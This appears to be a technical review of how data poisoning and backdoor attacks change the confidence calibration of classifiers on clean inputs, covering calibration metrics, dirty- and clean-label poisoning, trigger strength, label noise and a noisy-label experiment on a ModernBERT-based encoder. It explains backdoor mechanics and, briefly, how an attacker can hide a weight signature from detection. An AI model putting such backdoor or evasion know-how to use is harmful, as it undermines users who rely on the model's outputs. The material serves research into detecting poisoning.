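# Calibration shifts on clean inputs after data poisoning and backdoor training

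## How calibration is measured and what a backdoor is

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for a message. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and they output a probability, called the confidence, along with the predicted class. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a classifier is well calibrated, 80% of the predictions it makes at 80% confidence are right. Calibration matters wherever people act on the confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a diagnosis system that hands over to a doctor when its confidence is low.

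Data poisoning is deliberate tampering with a classifier's training data. In a backdoor attack, which is a form of data poisoning, the attacker plants a hidden rule that makes the classifier give a chosen answer whenever a certain mark appears in the input. The classifier is supposed to work as before on ordinary inputs, and researchers usually check this by comparing accuracy. However, the classifier's confidence can change while its accuracy stays the same.

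### From logits to calibration error

For an input $x$ and $K$ possible classes, the last layer of the network produces $K$ real numbers, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted class $\hat{y}$ is the one with the largest probability, and the confidence $\hat{c}$ is that largest probability. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling all three logits leaves the prediction as it was and raises the confidence to 0.87. Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, whereas confidence also depends on how far ahead of the others it is. (Temperature scaling, a common repair for bad calibration, uses this freedom: it divides all logits by a single fitted number.)

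Perfect calibration means that, for every value $c$, predictions made with confidence $c$ are right with probability $c$. Nobody can check this directly on a finite test set, because confidence is continuous and hardly any two images share exactly the same value. The usual way round the problem is to sort the $n$ test predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, often ten or fifteen bins of equal width, and to compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions there. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the weighted average of the differences:

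$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$. Without the absolute value, and with confidence first, the same sum gives the calibration gap, which is simply mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole test set:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl( \hat{c}_i - \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i] \bigr)$$

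The bracketed indicator is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative gap means underconfidence. The order of subtraction varies between papers. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026), for example, computes ECE from correctness minus confidence, so overconfidence gives a negative gap before the absolute value removes the sign.

Two older measures need no bins. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score both compare the full set of probabilities with the true class $y_i$:

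$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}(x_i) \qquad\quad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl( p_k(x_i) - \mathbf{1}[k = y_i] \bigr)^2$$

Lower is better for both. On average, no set of probabilities scores better than the true one. The two scores differ in how heavily they penalize a confident mistake. An image whose true class received a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the NLL sum, and there is no upper limit, while a single image can never add more than 2 to the Brier sum. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) points out that both have a drawback as measures of calibration, because they mix it with accuracy. If NLL rises after poisoning, the cause may be worse calibration or more wrong answers.

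### A worked example

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 test images and its predictions fall into three groups.

| Images | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.010 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 700 | 0.98 | 0.95 | +0.03 | 0.021 |

The ECE is 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. Mean confidence is 90.6% and accuracy 89.5%, so the calibration gap is +1.1 points.

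A reliability diagram plots the same information, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the accuracy of each bin as a bar. If calibration is perfect, the top of every bar lies on the diagonal. A bar that rises above the diagonal shows underconfidence, and one that stops below it shows overconfidence. In the example, the bar at 0.60 reaches 0.70, ten points above the diagonal, and the bar at 0.98 ends three points below it. The bar at 0.98 contributes twice as much to the ECE despite its smaller gap, because the bar at 0.60 represents only 100 images. The diagram doesn't show this because all its bars have the same width, however many images they represent. Guo and colleagues therefore print a confidence histogram above each diagram to show how the predictions spread over the confidence range. Most modern networks make the bulk of their predictions with confidence near 1, so one or two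 bins determine most of the ECE.

If the confidence on the 700 images drops from 0.98 to 0.92 while every predicted class stays the same, accuracy is still 89.5%. The error in the third group changes from +0.03 to −0.03, but ECE is still 3.1 points because it ignores the sign. The calibration gap goes from +1.1 to −3.1 points. Comparing only accuracy and ECE would therefore miss that mean confidence fell by more than four points and that the classifier went from mildly overconfident to underconfident.

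In practice, people can mistake underconfidence for overconfidence when they read an ECE. Nandakishore (2026), in *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, re-tested a released model that answers fixed-choice questions about business workflows such as invoices and security alerts. The model's documentation reported an ECE of about 0.21 and read as a warning about overconfidence. In the re-test, mean confidence was 0.553 and accuracy was 0.767, a gap of −0.214, and the model was underconfident in every bin. When all bins err in the same direction, ECE equals the absolute value of the gap however the bins are drawn, and Nandakishore got 0.214 with ten, fifteen and twenty bins.

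The example also shows that calibration error can be a small part of a Brier score. The simplest version of the score is the squared difference between the confidence and 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. Within a group of predictions with the same confidence, its average is the sum of the squared calibration error, $(\text{conf} - \text{acc})^2$, and $\text{acc}(1 - \text{acc})$, which depends only on accuracy. For the three groups above, the total is 0.088, of which calibration error contributes less than 0.002. A shift in confidence large enough to matter to a user could therefore be too small to see in a Brier score rounded to two decimal places.

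### What ECE can miss

The loss of sign is ECE's simplest defect. A worse one is that errors in opposite directions can cancel when they fall in the same bin. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) constructed a case with 1,000 predictions: 450 at confidence 0.52, all wrong, and 550 at confidence 0.58, all right. With ten bins, all of them fall between 0.5 and 0.6, where average confidence is 0.553 and accuracy is 0.55. The resulting ECE of 0.003 suggests almost perfect calibration, though confidence is far from accuracy in both groups. The calibration gap misses the problem too, because it averages over all predictions and is also 0.3 percentage points. With twenty bins, the two groups separate and the ECE rises to 0.465.

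*Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) describes a trade-off in choosing the number of bins. With unlimited data, merging bins can only lower the measured error, because deviations cancel. On a real test set, using more bins leaves fewer images in each, so chance differences between confidence and accuracy add to the measured error. These differences don't average out to zero because ECE uses their absolute values, and *V-ECE* (2026) notes that the binned estimate is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that this bias is systematically worse for better-calibrated models and smaller test samples. In poisoning studies, ECEs are therefore not comparable if they come from test sets of different sizes, such as 1,000 and 10,000 images, or from different binning schemes.

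Chance also affects the calibration gap, but in a simpler way. In the worked example, the gap is +1.1 points and its standard error is about 0.9, so the gap is hardly distinguishable from zero. The standard error would be about 0.3 with 10,000 images, the size of the test set of CIFAR-10 (a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes).

Another weakness of ECE is that it pools all classes, so it can hide miscalibration in the one class a backdoor attack targets. If confidence is ten points too high on a tenth of the images and exactly right on the rest, the ECE is at most one point. Nixon and colleagues therefore recommend computing the error for each class separately and then averaging. After one standard repair of a CIFAR-10 classifier, the ordinary ECE was 0.0070, but the class-by-class version was 0.0212. ECE also ignores every probability except the top one. In a test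 on handwritten digits with some training labels assigned at random, the share of sizeable probabilities that ECE ignored grew with the amount of label noise.

A classifier can have a low ECE even if its confidence is not useful. If it assigned 0.895 to every image in the worked example, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not help tell doubtful cases from safe ones. Mucsányi and colleagues describe this as a way of gaming the metric.

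An ECE means little without a comparison to a model trained the same way on clean data. Networks trained on clean data are often miscalibrated too, by widely varying amounts. With fifteen bins, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 4.6% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, 16.5% for the same design on the hundred-class CIFAR-100, and 0.44% for another deep network on photographs of house numbers. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still describes the miscalibration of modern networks as significant and usually in the direction of overconfidence. But this depends on the type of network, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that several recent image-model families are both accurate and well calibrated. An ECE of 5% after poisoning could therefore be worse than the clean baseline for one architecture and better for another.

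### Data poisoning and backdoors

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. Untargeted attacks are meant to make the classifier worse overall, and targeted attacks are meant to cause mistakes on particular inputs. A backdoor attack makes the classifier misbehave only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chooses, such as a few coloured pixels in the corner of an image or an odd phrase in a text. The target class is the class the attacker wants the classifier to assign to inputs with the trigger.

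To plant a backdoor through the data, the attacker adds the trigger to some training samples. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of attack by how they treat the labels. In a dirty-label attack, the chosen samples come from other classes and the attacker relabels them as the target class. For example, a picture of a truck gets the trigger and the label "deer". In a clean-label attack, the chosen samples already belong to the target class and keep their correct label, so a person checking the data sees pictures of deer labelled "deer". Clean-label attacks are harder to spot. They are also generally harder to carry out, because the network can already predict the label from the sample's content and is less likely to rely on the trigger.

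A dirty-label attack puts wrong labels into the training set and a clean-label attack does not, so only a dirty-label attack can affect calibration through wrong labels.

The poisoning rate $r$ is the share of training samples that the attacker has altered. Even a low rate can affect a large share of one class. For example, in a training set of 50,000 images split equally into ten classes, a dirty-label attack at $r = 1\%$ alters 500 images from the other nine classes and relabels them as the target class. The target class grows from 5,000 to 5,500 images, so one in eleven is poisoned. A clean-label attack cannot alter more images than the target class contains, which in CIFAR-100 is 1% of the training data.

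*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes training as minimising a single loss summed over the clean and poisoned samples. The network learns the task from the clean samples and learns to connect the trigger with the target class from the poisoned ones. The overview sets two conditions for a successful attack, each with its own measure. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the classifier assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is accuracy on test inputs without a trigger, and it should be about the same as that of a classifier trained on clean data. The overview calls this second condition stealthiness at test time. It concerns only predicted classes, so a backdoored model could satisfy it fully and still be much more or much less confident than its clean counterpart.

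Attack success rate, like ECE, needs a clean baseline. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), a model trained on clean labels classified 0.1% of triggered trucks as "deer" but 6.1% of triggered dogs as "cat", because it confuses dogs with cats even without a trigger.

Clean accuracy and attack success rate are the most common measures, although many papers omit them. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that about 65% of those at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences reported attack success rate. Only about 48% and 39%, respectively, reported clean accuracy. The most common poisoning rates were 1% and 5%. The survey groups the usual metrics into task performance, detection capability and efficiency, and lists no calibration measure. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025)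 similarly lists clean performance, attack success and the rates at which defences detect triggers. Newer experiments use similar metrics. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares label flipping and backdoors on two image collections using accuracy, precision, recall, F1 (which combines precision and recall) and attack success rate. All of these can be computed from the predicted classes alone, without using the probabilities that neural classifiers also produce.

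Most of the evidence that a backdoor leaves ordinary behaviour intact concerns accuracy. It doesn't show whether confidence on clean inputs changes when clean accuracy stays the same, or in which direction. Testing this directly requires training one model on poisoned data and an otherwise identical model on clean data, then measuring both the calibration gap and the ECE on the same clean test images. Few experiments do this, so much of the argument has to start from how poisoned samples affect a network during training.

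## How poisoned samples can alter confidence on clean inputs

A backdoor does not have to change confidence on clean inputs. If no clean input contains the trigger, the poisoned samples provide no evidence about the right class for a clean input. A learner that estimated probabilities perfectly would therefore give clean inputs the same probabilities with or without the poisoned samples. If a real network's confidence on clean inputs does shift, an assumption behind this argument must be false.

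### The case for no shift

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, give the argument a mathematical form. Their attacker selects each training sample with probability $r$, whatever its class, adds the same trigger to every selected sample and relabels it as the target class. The attacker cannot interfere with training in any other way. The training data are then a mixture of clean data, with weight $1-r$, and backdoor data, with weight $r$. Let $P_{\text{cl}}$ stand for probabilities under the clean data and $P_{\text{poi}}$ for probabilities under the mixture. If the backdoor data have zero density at a clean input $x$, then for every class $k$

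$$P_{\text{poi}}(k \mid x) = \frac{(1-r)\,P_{\text{cl}}(x, k)}{(1-r)\,P_{\text{cl}}(x)} = P_{\text{cl}}(k \mid x)$$

The factor $1-r$ cancels because the attacker takes the same share of samples from every class.

For the density to be exactly zero, the trigger has to move samples in a direction in which clean data do not vary at all. Photographs probably don't meet this condition perfectly. A white square in the corner works as a trigger, but some clean photographs have white corners too. Where clean and backdoor data overlap, the formula that Wang, Kundu and colleagues derive for two classes can be rearranged and extended to any number of classes:

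$$P_{\text{poi}}(k \mid x) = \bigl(1 - w(x)\bigr)\,P_{\text{cl}}(k \mid x) + w(x)\,\mathbf{1}[k = t]$$

Here $t$ is the target class and $w(x)$ is the share of the training data at $x$ that is poisoned. Every class loses the same proportion of its probability, and the target class gains the total amount lost. A stronger trigger moves the poisoned samples further from the clean ones and makes $w(x)$ smaller.

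The learner must also be good at estimating probabilities. With no overlap, Wang, Kundu and colleagues bound its average error on clean inputs by $1/(1-r)$ times its ordinary error on the poisoned data, which is a factor of 1.11 at $r = 10\%$. This error is the distance between estimated and true probabilities, so the bound limits miscalibration as well as wrong answers. The bound can't be calculated for a particular deep network, because nobody knows how far the network's estimates are from the true probabilities. The paper's experiments measure only accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 90% with a faint trigger (pixel value 15 out of 255) and 93% with one twice as bright, which fits the idea that a stronger trigger interferes less with clean inputs.

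A poisoned sample can leave a linear model's confidence on clean inputs unchanged if it points in a direction that clean data never use, such as a pixel that is always black in clean images. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best linear classifier trained with one such sample splits into two perpendicular parts, one fitted to the clean data and one to the poison. Clean inputs have no component in the poison's direction, so their scores, and any confidence computed from those scores, are identical to those of a model trained without the poison. However, this poisoned sample contains only the trigger. In most attacks, a poisoned sample is a real image with a trigger added, and the rest of the image overlaps with clean data.

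### When the network misses some triggers

If the network does not use the trigger in some poisoned samples, it cannot distinguish them from ordinary images, and their wrong labels act as label noise. The missed fraction $u$ is the share of poisoned samples whose trigger the network does not use.

Take a dirty-label attack that draws poison evenly from all classes at $r = 10\%$. Among 100 training images that resemble a given clean truck, 90 have the label "truck" and 10 have a trigger and the target label, "deer". If the network uses the trigger in eight of the ten, it learns to treat those eight separately. That leaves 92 images that look like ordinary trucks, two of which have the label "deer". A network that reproduces the label frequencies in its training data will therefore give a clean truck a probability of 2/92, or 2.2%, of being a deer. In general, the probability of the target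 class for a clean image from another class is

$$q = \frac{ur}{(1-r) + ur}$$

If the network misses every trigger ($u = 1$), then $q = r$. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence Matters*, write down the training loss for this extreme case. They assume that the trigger is too small to matter, so a share of each class simply appears under the target label. Minimising that loss gives the target class a probability equal to the poisoned share, in agreement with the formula. (In their experiments the confidence of clean data stayed roughly stable as the poisoning rate varied.)

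The predicted class changes only if $q$ exceeds one half, which requires $ur > 1 - r$ and is therefore impossible at any poisoning rate below 50%. Below that rate, confidence in the correct class falls from 1 to $1-q$ while accuracy does not change. Clean images of the target class are unaffected because their poisoned copies keep the right label. With ten balanced classes, otherwise perfect predictions and $u = 1$, 90% of test images lose 10 points of confidence, and the calibration gap is −9 points.

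| Poisoning rate $r$ | Missed fraction $u$ | Target-class probability $q$ | Calibration gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 10.0% | −9.0 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 2.2% | −2.0 |
| 5% | 1 | 5.0% | −4.5 |
| 5% | 0.2 | 1.0% | −0.9 |
| 1% | 1 | 1.0% | −0.9 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.2% | −0.2 |

Many dirty-label attacks draw the 10% only from the nine other classes. In that case, 11.1% of each of those classes is poisoned and the gap at $u = 1$ is −10 points.

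When the clean model is uncertain about an image, poisoning can change the predicted class. The prediction switches to the target class if the true class leads it by less than $ur/(1-r)$. At $r = 10\%$ and $u = 1$, this threshold is about 11 points, so accuracy can drop slightly on borderline cases. Poisoning also raises confidence on images that the clean model assigns to the target class with moderate confidence. A probability of 70% for "deer" becomes 73%, although the image is no more likely to be a deer. The poisoned model should therefore be underconfident in the other classes and mildly overconfident in the target class.

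Attack success rate roughly indicates $u$ if test triggers work about as well as training triggers. If an attack at $r = 10\%$ succeeds 99% of the time, $u$ is near 0.01, $q$ is about 0.1% and the gap is −0.1 points, which is too small to detect with 10,000 test images. By this reasoning, a strong backdoor disturbs clean confidence less than a weak one. Some evidence suggests that networks represent poisoned samples as a separate group even when they are rare. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) reports that, with 1% poison in CIFAR-10, the poisoned samples formed a tighter cluster in the network's last-layer features than the clean classes did.

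The formula is derived by assuming that the network either uses or misses each trigger and that it reproduces label frequencies. Whether trained networks reproduce label frequencies is an empirical question.

### The same effect in linear models

Theory for linear models reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a missed fraction. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) studies two classes of points scattered around opposite centres. The attacker takes some points from one class, shifts them by a trigger of adjustable strength and flips their labels. At zero strength, the poison is pure label noise. The paper analyses the average score of clean inputs, where an input's score is its distance from the decision boundary multiplied by the length of the weight vector. In logistic regression, a higher score means higher confidence.

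Flynn and colleagues prove that, as the trigger becomes very strong, the model converges to the one trained without the poisoned samples. They also prove, under a condition on the shape of the data, that the average clean score is lower than in that model when the trigger has zero strength. For intermediate strengths, they show that the score rises steadily with trigger strength under squared loss. Their formula implies that 5% poison with no visible trigger lowers the score by 5 to 10% compared with a very strong trigger. For logistic loss, they show only that a single training step, starting from the unpoisoned model, lowers the score.

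With far more samples than input dimensions, these changes in the score do not affect clean accuracy, because accuracy depends on the direction of the weight vector, while confidence also depends on its length. A weak trigger can therefore make the model less confident at the same accuracy, which matches the missed-fraction formula. With fewer samples, random error in the weights makes accuracy fall as well. Flynn and colleagues found this on two classes of CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, where clean accuracy rose with trigger strength in both logistic regression and ResNet-18, a common image network. They did not measure calibration.

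Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, find a different pattern in a model that also has an adjustable offset, where the attacker again poisons only one of two classes. To first order in the poisoning rate, clean inputs from the poisoned class move closer to the decision boundary, and clean inputs from the target class move away from it by the same amount. The extra errors in the poisoned class cancel the errors avoided in the target class, so total accuracy changes only at second order.

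This analysis computes margins from a least-squares score, so applying its results to confidence is an inference. If a classifier's probabilities shifted the same way, it would be underconfident when it predicted the poisoned class and overconfident when it predicted the target class. These two errors could cancel in both the calibration gap and the ECE, so only measuring calibration class by class would reliably show the shift.

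The same paper suggests that networks miss fewer triggers than linear theory predicts. An attacker who uses 100 times fewer poisoned samples needs a trigger ten times as strong if the model's features are fixed, but only about three times as strong if the model learns its features.

### Memorised labels

The missed-fraction formula assumes that a network averages over conflicting labels, but a large network trained until it fits every label may not do this. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) describes a test on CIFAR-10 images labelled as animals or objects, with 30% of the cats mislabelled as objects. The network fitted all the training labels, including the wrong ones. It then classified roughly 30% of the test cats as objects and made few extra mistakes on other animals. A network that averaged would have classified nearly all the test cats as animals, with about 70% confidence.

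If poisoned samples with missed triggers have the same effect, the sign of the calibration gap reverses. At $r = 10\%$ and $u = 1$, the network would assign about 10% of clean non-target images to the target class, so accuracy would fall by nine points. If confidence stayed near 100%, the gap would be +9 points instead of −9. The high confidence is a conjecture, since the cat experiment shows where the errors fall but not how confident the network is. It is plausible because the usual training loss keeps falling as confidence rises on samples that the network already assigns to their training labels, including mislabelled ones.

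Whether confidence rises or falls may also depend on when training stops, because a network could average over conflicting labels early in training and memorise them later. Long training is common in this literature. For example, Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, trained most of their backdoored networks for 350 passes through the data, although the training error reached zero after about 120. Clean accuracy helps to tell the two cases apart, because averaging leaves it almost unchanged and memorising lowers it. When the network misses 20% of the triggers at $r = 10\%$, the predicted loss of accuracy is two points, which a careful comparison with a clean model could detect. Experiments on wrong labels without any trigger test this more directly.

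### Larger weights for the target class

A backdoor (or "trojan") can also leave traces in a network's last layer, which turns features into logits. Each class has its own row of weights in this layer, and its logit is the sum of the features multiplied by those weights, usually plus a constant. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the target class's row tends to have an unusually large average weight.

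Their explanation is based on the training updates. Each sample adds a positive multiple of its features to its labelled class's row in the final layer's weight matrix and subtracts multiples of them from the other rows. Normally, each row receives positive contributions only from images of its own class. Poisoned samples come from every class but have the target label, so the target row receives positive contributions from images of all classes. In most networks the features cannot be negative, so these contributions raise the row's average weight.

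Fields and colleagues detect the outlier by dividing the gap between the largest and second-largest row averages by the range of all the averages. They tested this on 174 backdoored and 502 clean networks. When the triggers were small coloured polygons, one threshold missed 2% of the backdoored networks and falsely flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Triggers that apply a photo filter to the whole image were harder to detect. The paper's text gives a 2% miss rate and a 9% false-alarm rate for these, but its table lists a 16% miss rate at the same false-alarm rate. The signal was stronger when the attacker had poisoned more of the data.

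The method also failed on a network that estimates age. An attack raised the average weight of the target row, but that average started so low that the row still did not stand out. An attacker who knows about the test can hide the signature by penalising large target weights during training. In Fields and colleagues' experiment on traffic signs, this penalty reduced clean accuracy from 97.6% to 95.8% and the attack success rate from 99.1% to 98.3%.

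A larger target row could raise the target logit for every clean image. Suppose that in a ten-class network the correct logit leads each of the others by 6, which gives a confidence of 97.8%. If the target logit rises by 2, confidence falls to 96.3% on clean images from the other classes and rises to 99.7% on clean images of the target class. No predictions change, and mean confidence falls by about 1.2 percentage points. Missed triggers produce the same pattern, but a larger target row could produce it even if the network recognised every trigger.

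Both the existence and the size of this effect are conjecture. Clean images of other classes keep pushing the target logit down throughout training, which may completely cancel the increase on clean inputs. Fields and colleagues measured weights but did not report logits or confidence on clean inputs.

### Weaker neural collapse

Neural collapse is a geometric pattern that appears when a classifier continues to train after it has fitted all its training data. The final-layer features of each class converge towards their mean. The class means become equal in length and as far apart as possible, and the rows of the final layer's weight matrix align with them. The network then assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean. In a fully collapsed network, all training images of a class have the same logits, and by symmetry the confidence is the same for every class.

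A backdoor breaks this symmetry because it has to send images of every class to one target class. Gu and colleagues found weaker collapse in backdoored networks than in clean ones, but the effect varied by dataset. On traffic signs, their measure of feature spread within classes rose from 0.16 in the clean network to 1.35 with 5% poison and 5.06 with 20%. On CIFAR-10, the spread did not differ significantly. On CIFAR-100, it was slightly lower with 5% poison than in the clean network, but the lengths of the weight rows varied more.

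The target class could account for part of the increase in spread. Gu and colleagues define the target class to include the poisoned samples, so it contains both genuine images and triggered images from elsewhere. Each group could be tightly clustered, as in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, while the class as a whole is spread out. But the target class cannot explain everything. With 20% poison, the nearest-mean rule disagreed with the network's predictions on 16.8% of training images, averaged over the 43 traffic-sign classes, and a single class can contribute at most 2.3 points to that average.

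If clean images from other classes do spread out more, some of them will lie closer to a decision boundary, and the network should be less confident about them. If the classes also lose their symmetry, confidence should vary more from class to class. Both are conjectures, since Gu and colleagues did not measure calibration and took their measurements on training images, not new ones.

It is particularly unclear whether the target class becomes more or less confident. Gu and colleagues found that the target class has a shorter row of weights and a shorter class mean than the others, which would tend to lower its logit on its own clean images. Fields and colleagues found that its row has a larger average weight, which would tend to raise that logit. The two findings are compatible, since a row of many small positive weights can have a high average and a short length. In some of their backdoored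 networks, Fields and colleagues saw small positive weights replace negative ones in the target row.

A backdoor doesn't need an asymmetric last layer. When Gu and colleagues fixed that layer's weights in a perfectly symmetric arrangement before training on data that was 10% poisoned, the attack still succeeded 91% of the time.

### Clean-label poison

*Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a clean-label attack in which the attacker adds the trigger to a share $\alpha$ of the target-class samples and changes nothing else. A missed trigger therefore adds no label noise, and the missed-fraction formula does not apply.

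The argument for no shift doesn't apply fully either, because the attacker takes samples from only one class. Suppose the network recognises every trigger and treats the triggered deer separately. Fewer deer then remain among the ordinary images, and the network underestimates how common deer are. If a clean image has a true probability $s$ of being a deer, an ideal learner trained on the poisoned data would give

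$$P_{\text{poi}}(\text{deer} \mid x) = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,s}{1 - \alpha s}$$

With $\alpha = 10\%$, which is 1% of a ten-class training set, a 60% probability of deer falls to 57%. With $\alpha = 50\%$ it falls to 43%, and the prediction changes if there is only one other plausible class. Images that are certainly deer or certainly not deer keep their probabilities.

Missed triggers in a dirty-label attack should raise the probability of the target class, whereas recognised triggers in a clean-label attack should lower it, but only for ambiguous images. Both predictions are derived for an ideal learner. Yu and colleagues' own guarantee for clean inputs bounds the error, not the confidence. The bound is a multiple of the error on the poisoned training set, plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. The multiple rises from 4 without poison to 6 when half of the target class is poisoned.

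Some clean-label triggers may act more like wrong labels than this suggests. Yu and colleagues build part of their trigger from adversarial noise, a small change to an image that makes a network misclassify it. A deer altered this way may have features that the network associates with horses. If the network does not learn the trigger, it could instead learn to associate some of those features with deer, and its confidence on clean horse images might then fall much as it would with wrong labels. Testing this conjecture would require comparing confidence class by class after a clean-label attack with a low success rate.

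## Calibration after training on corrupted labels

A label-flipping attack changes some of the training labels but not the inputs. No training input contains a trigger, so every wrong label acts as label noise, which is the case $u = 1$ in the missed-fraction formula. A network that averages over the conflicting labels should become underconfident on clean inputs, while one that memorises them should probably become overconfident.

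Most experiments use random noise instead of a deliberate attack. Symmetric noise replaces a label with another class picked at random. Asymmetric noise always replaces a given class with the same wrong class, for example "truck" with "car", which is closer to what an attacker would do.

### A decision encoder trained on wrong labels

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured both the size and direction of the shift. They fine-tuned Laya, which Nandakishore had found underconfident as released. Laya is a decision encoder, a model that returns a probability for every answer option without writing text. It is built on ModernBERT-large, a text encoder with about 395 million parameters. The tasks included routing support tickets, sorting hardware failures and rating urgency.

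A language model wrote the 2,818 training rows and the 1,065 test items. Khan and Misri dropped any training row if the same model, asked again without seeing the intended answer, chose a different one. They then replaced 10%, 20% or 40% of the training labels with symmetric noise. In another run, they replaced 20% of the labels with a fixed "confusable" partner, the wrong option that the clean models gave the highest probability. The test labels stayed clean. Each run trained for four passes over the data, about 160 updates. They trained four models with different random seeds on clean labels, but only one model for each kind and level of noise.

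| Training labels | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Calibration gap (points) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.9 | 93.5 | +6.6 | 7.0 |
| 10% symmetric noise | 86.7 | 82.1 | −4.6 | 6.4 |
| 20% symmetric noise | 83.5 | 71.2 | −12.3 | 13.1 |
| 40% symmetric noise | 78.1 | 53.8 | −24.3 | 24.4 |
| 20% confusable-pair noise | 79.4 | 72.2 | −7.2 | 8.9 |

(Mean confidence here is the sum of accuracy and the calibration gap.)

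With 10% symmetric label noise, mean confidence fell by 11 points and accuracy by only 0.2. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from −1.7 to +1.4 points, so that change could easily be chance. The predicted answers didn't reveal the noise either, since the noisy model disagreed with a clean one on 8.1% of the test items, while two clean models disagreed with each other on 9.5%. One run per noise level is too few to trust small differences, but an 11-point fall in confidence is large given that the ECE of the four clean models ranged only from 6.6% to 7.3%.

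ECE barely moved at 10% noise because it ignores the sign of the gap. The model went from 6.6 points overconfident to 4.6 points underconfident, and these errors are similar in size. ECE is the sum of the overconfident and underconfident parts and the gap is their difference, so the two columns also show how much each part contributes. Overconfident bins account for 6.8 of the 7.0 points of ECE on clean labels, while underconfident bins account for 5.5 of the 6.4 at 10% noise. If the gap changes linearly between these two noise levels, it crosses zero at about 6% noise. A model trained there would probably have a lower ECE than the clean model, and comparing ECE alone would make it look as though wrong labels had improved its calibration.

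The size of the shift is close to what one would expect from a model calibrated to the corrupted labels instead of the true ones. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that there are two ways for a prediction to agree with a label under uniform noise. Either the prediction is right and the label is intact, or the prediction is wrong and the corrupted label happens to match it. For accuracy $A$, noise rate $\epsilon$ and $K$ classes, the share of predictions that agree with the labels is therefore

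$$A_{\text{noisy}} = (1-\epsilon)\,A + \epsilon\,\frac{1-A}{K-1}$$

For most of Laya's questions, $K$ lies between 3 and 12. At the three levels of symmetric noise, the formula gives roughly 79%, 68% and 50%. The measured mean confidence was three or four points higher at each level. So the noisy models were still slightly overconfident about labels like those in their training data, and underconfident about the true labels.

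Confusable-pair noise at 20% lowered mean confidence about as much as symmetric noise at 20%. Its calibration gap was smaller only because accuracy fell further, closer to the lowered confidence. Khan and Misri chose the confusable partners by looking at the test items, which may exaggerate the loss of accuracy.

Khan and Misri also name a serious limitation, which is that no run separates the effect of wrong labels in the training loss from their effect on temperature fitting. Laya's training ends by fitting one temperature for each type of question on a held-out tenth of the training rows. In the noisy runs, these rows contained the same share of wrong labels as the rest. Fitting a temperature to them lowers confidence by itself, even if the network has memorised the wrong labels and gives high confidence to everything. The underconfidence therefore results from the whole training recipe,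 and the network's own share of it is unknown. Khan and Misri also did not measure how well the network had fitted the wrong training labels.

ECE also varied with the number of training rows. With 20% symmetric noise, it was 7.4% after training on half of the rows and 13.1% after training on all of them.

### Before and after a network fits the noise

Large networks can fit even random labels, but they first learn the patterns that many samples share. When some labels are wrong, the network therefore learns the shared patterns early in training and fits the individual wrong labels later.

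Early in training, the network averages the noisy labels and is underconfident. With 40% wrong labels, it gives a typical truck only about a 60% probability of being a truck. Before a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise starts to fit the wrong labels, its confidence is well below its accuracy on test images, correctly labelled training images and mislabelled ones. The gap is larger with 40% noise than with 20%, and peaks at around 21,000 updates, when the network starts to fit the wrong labels.

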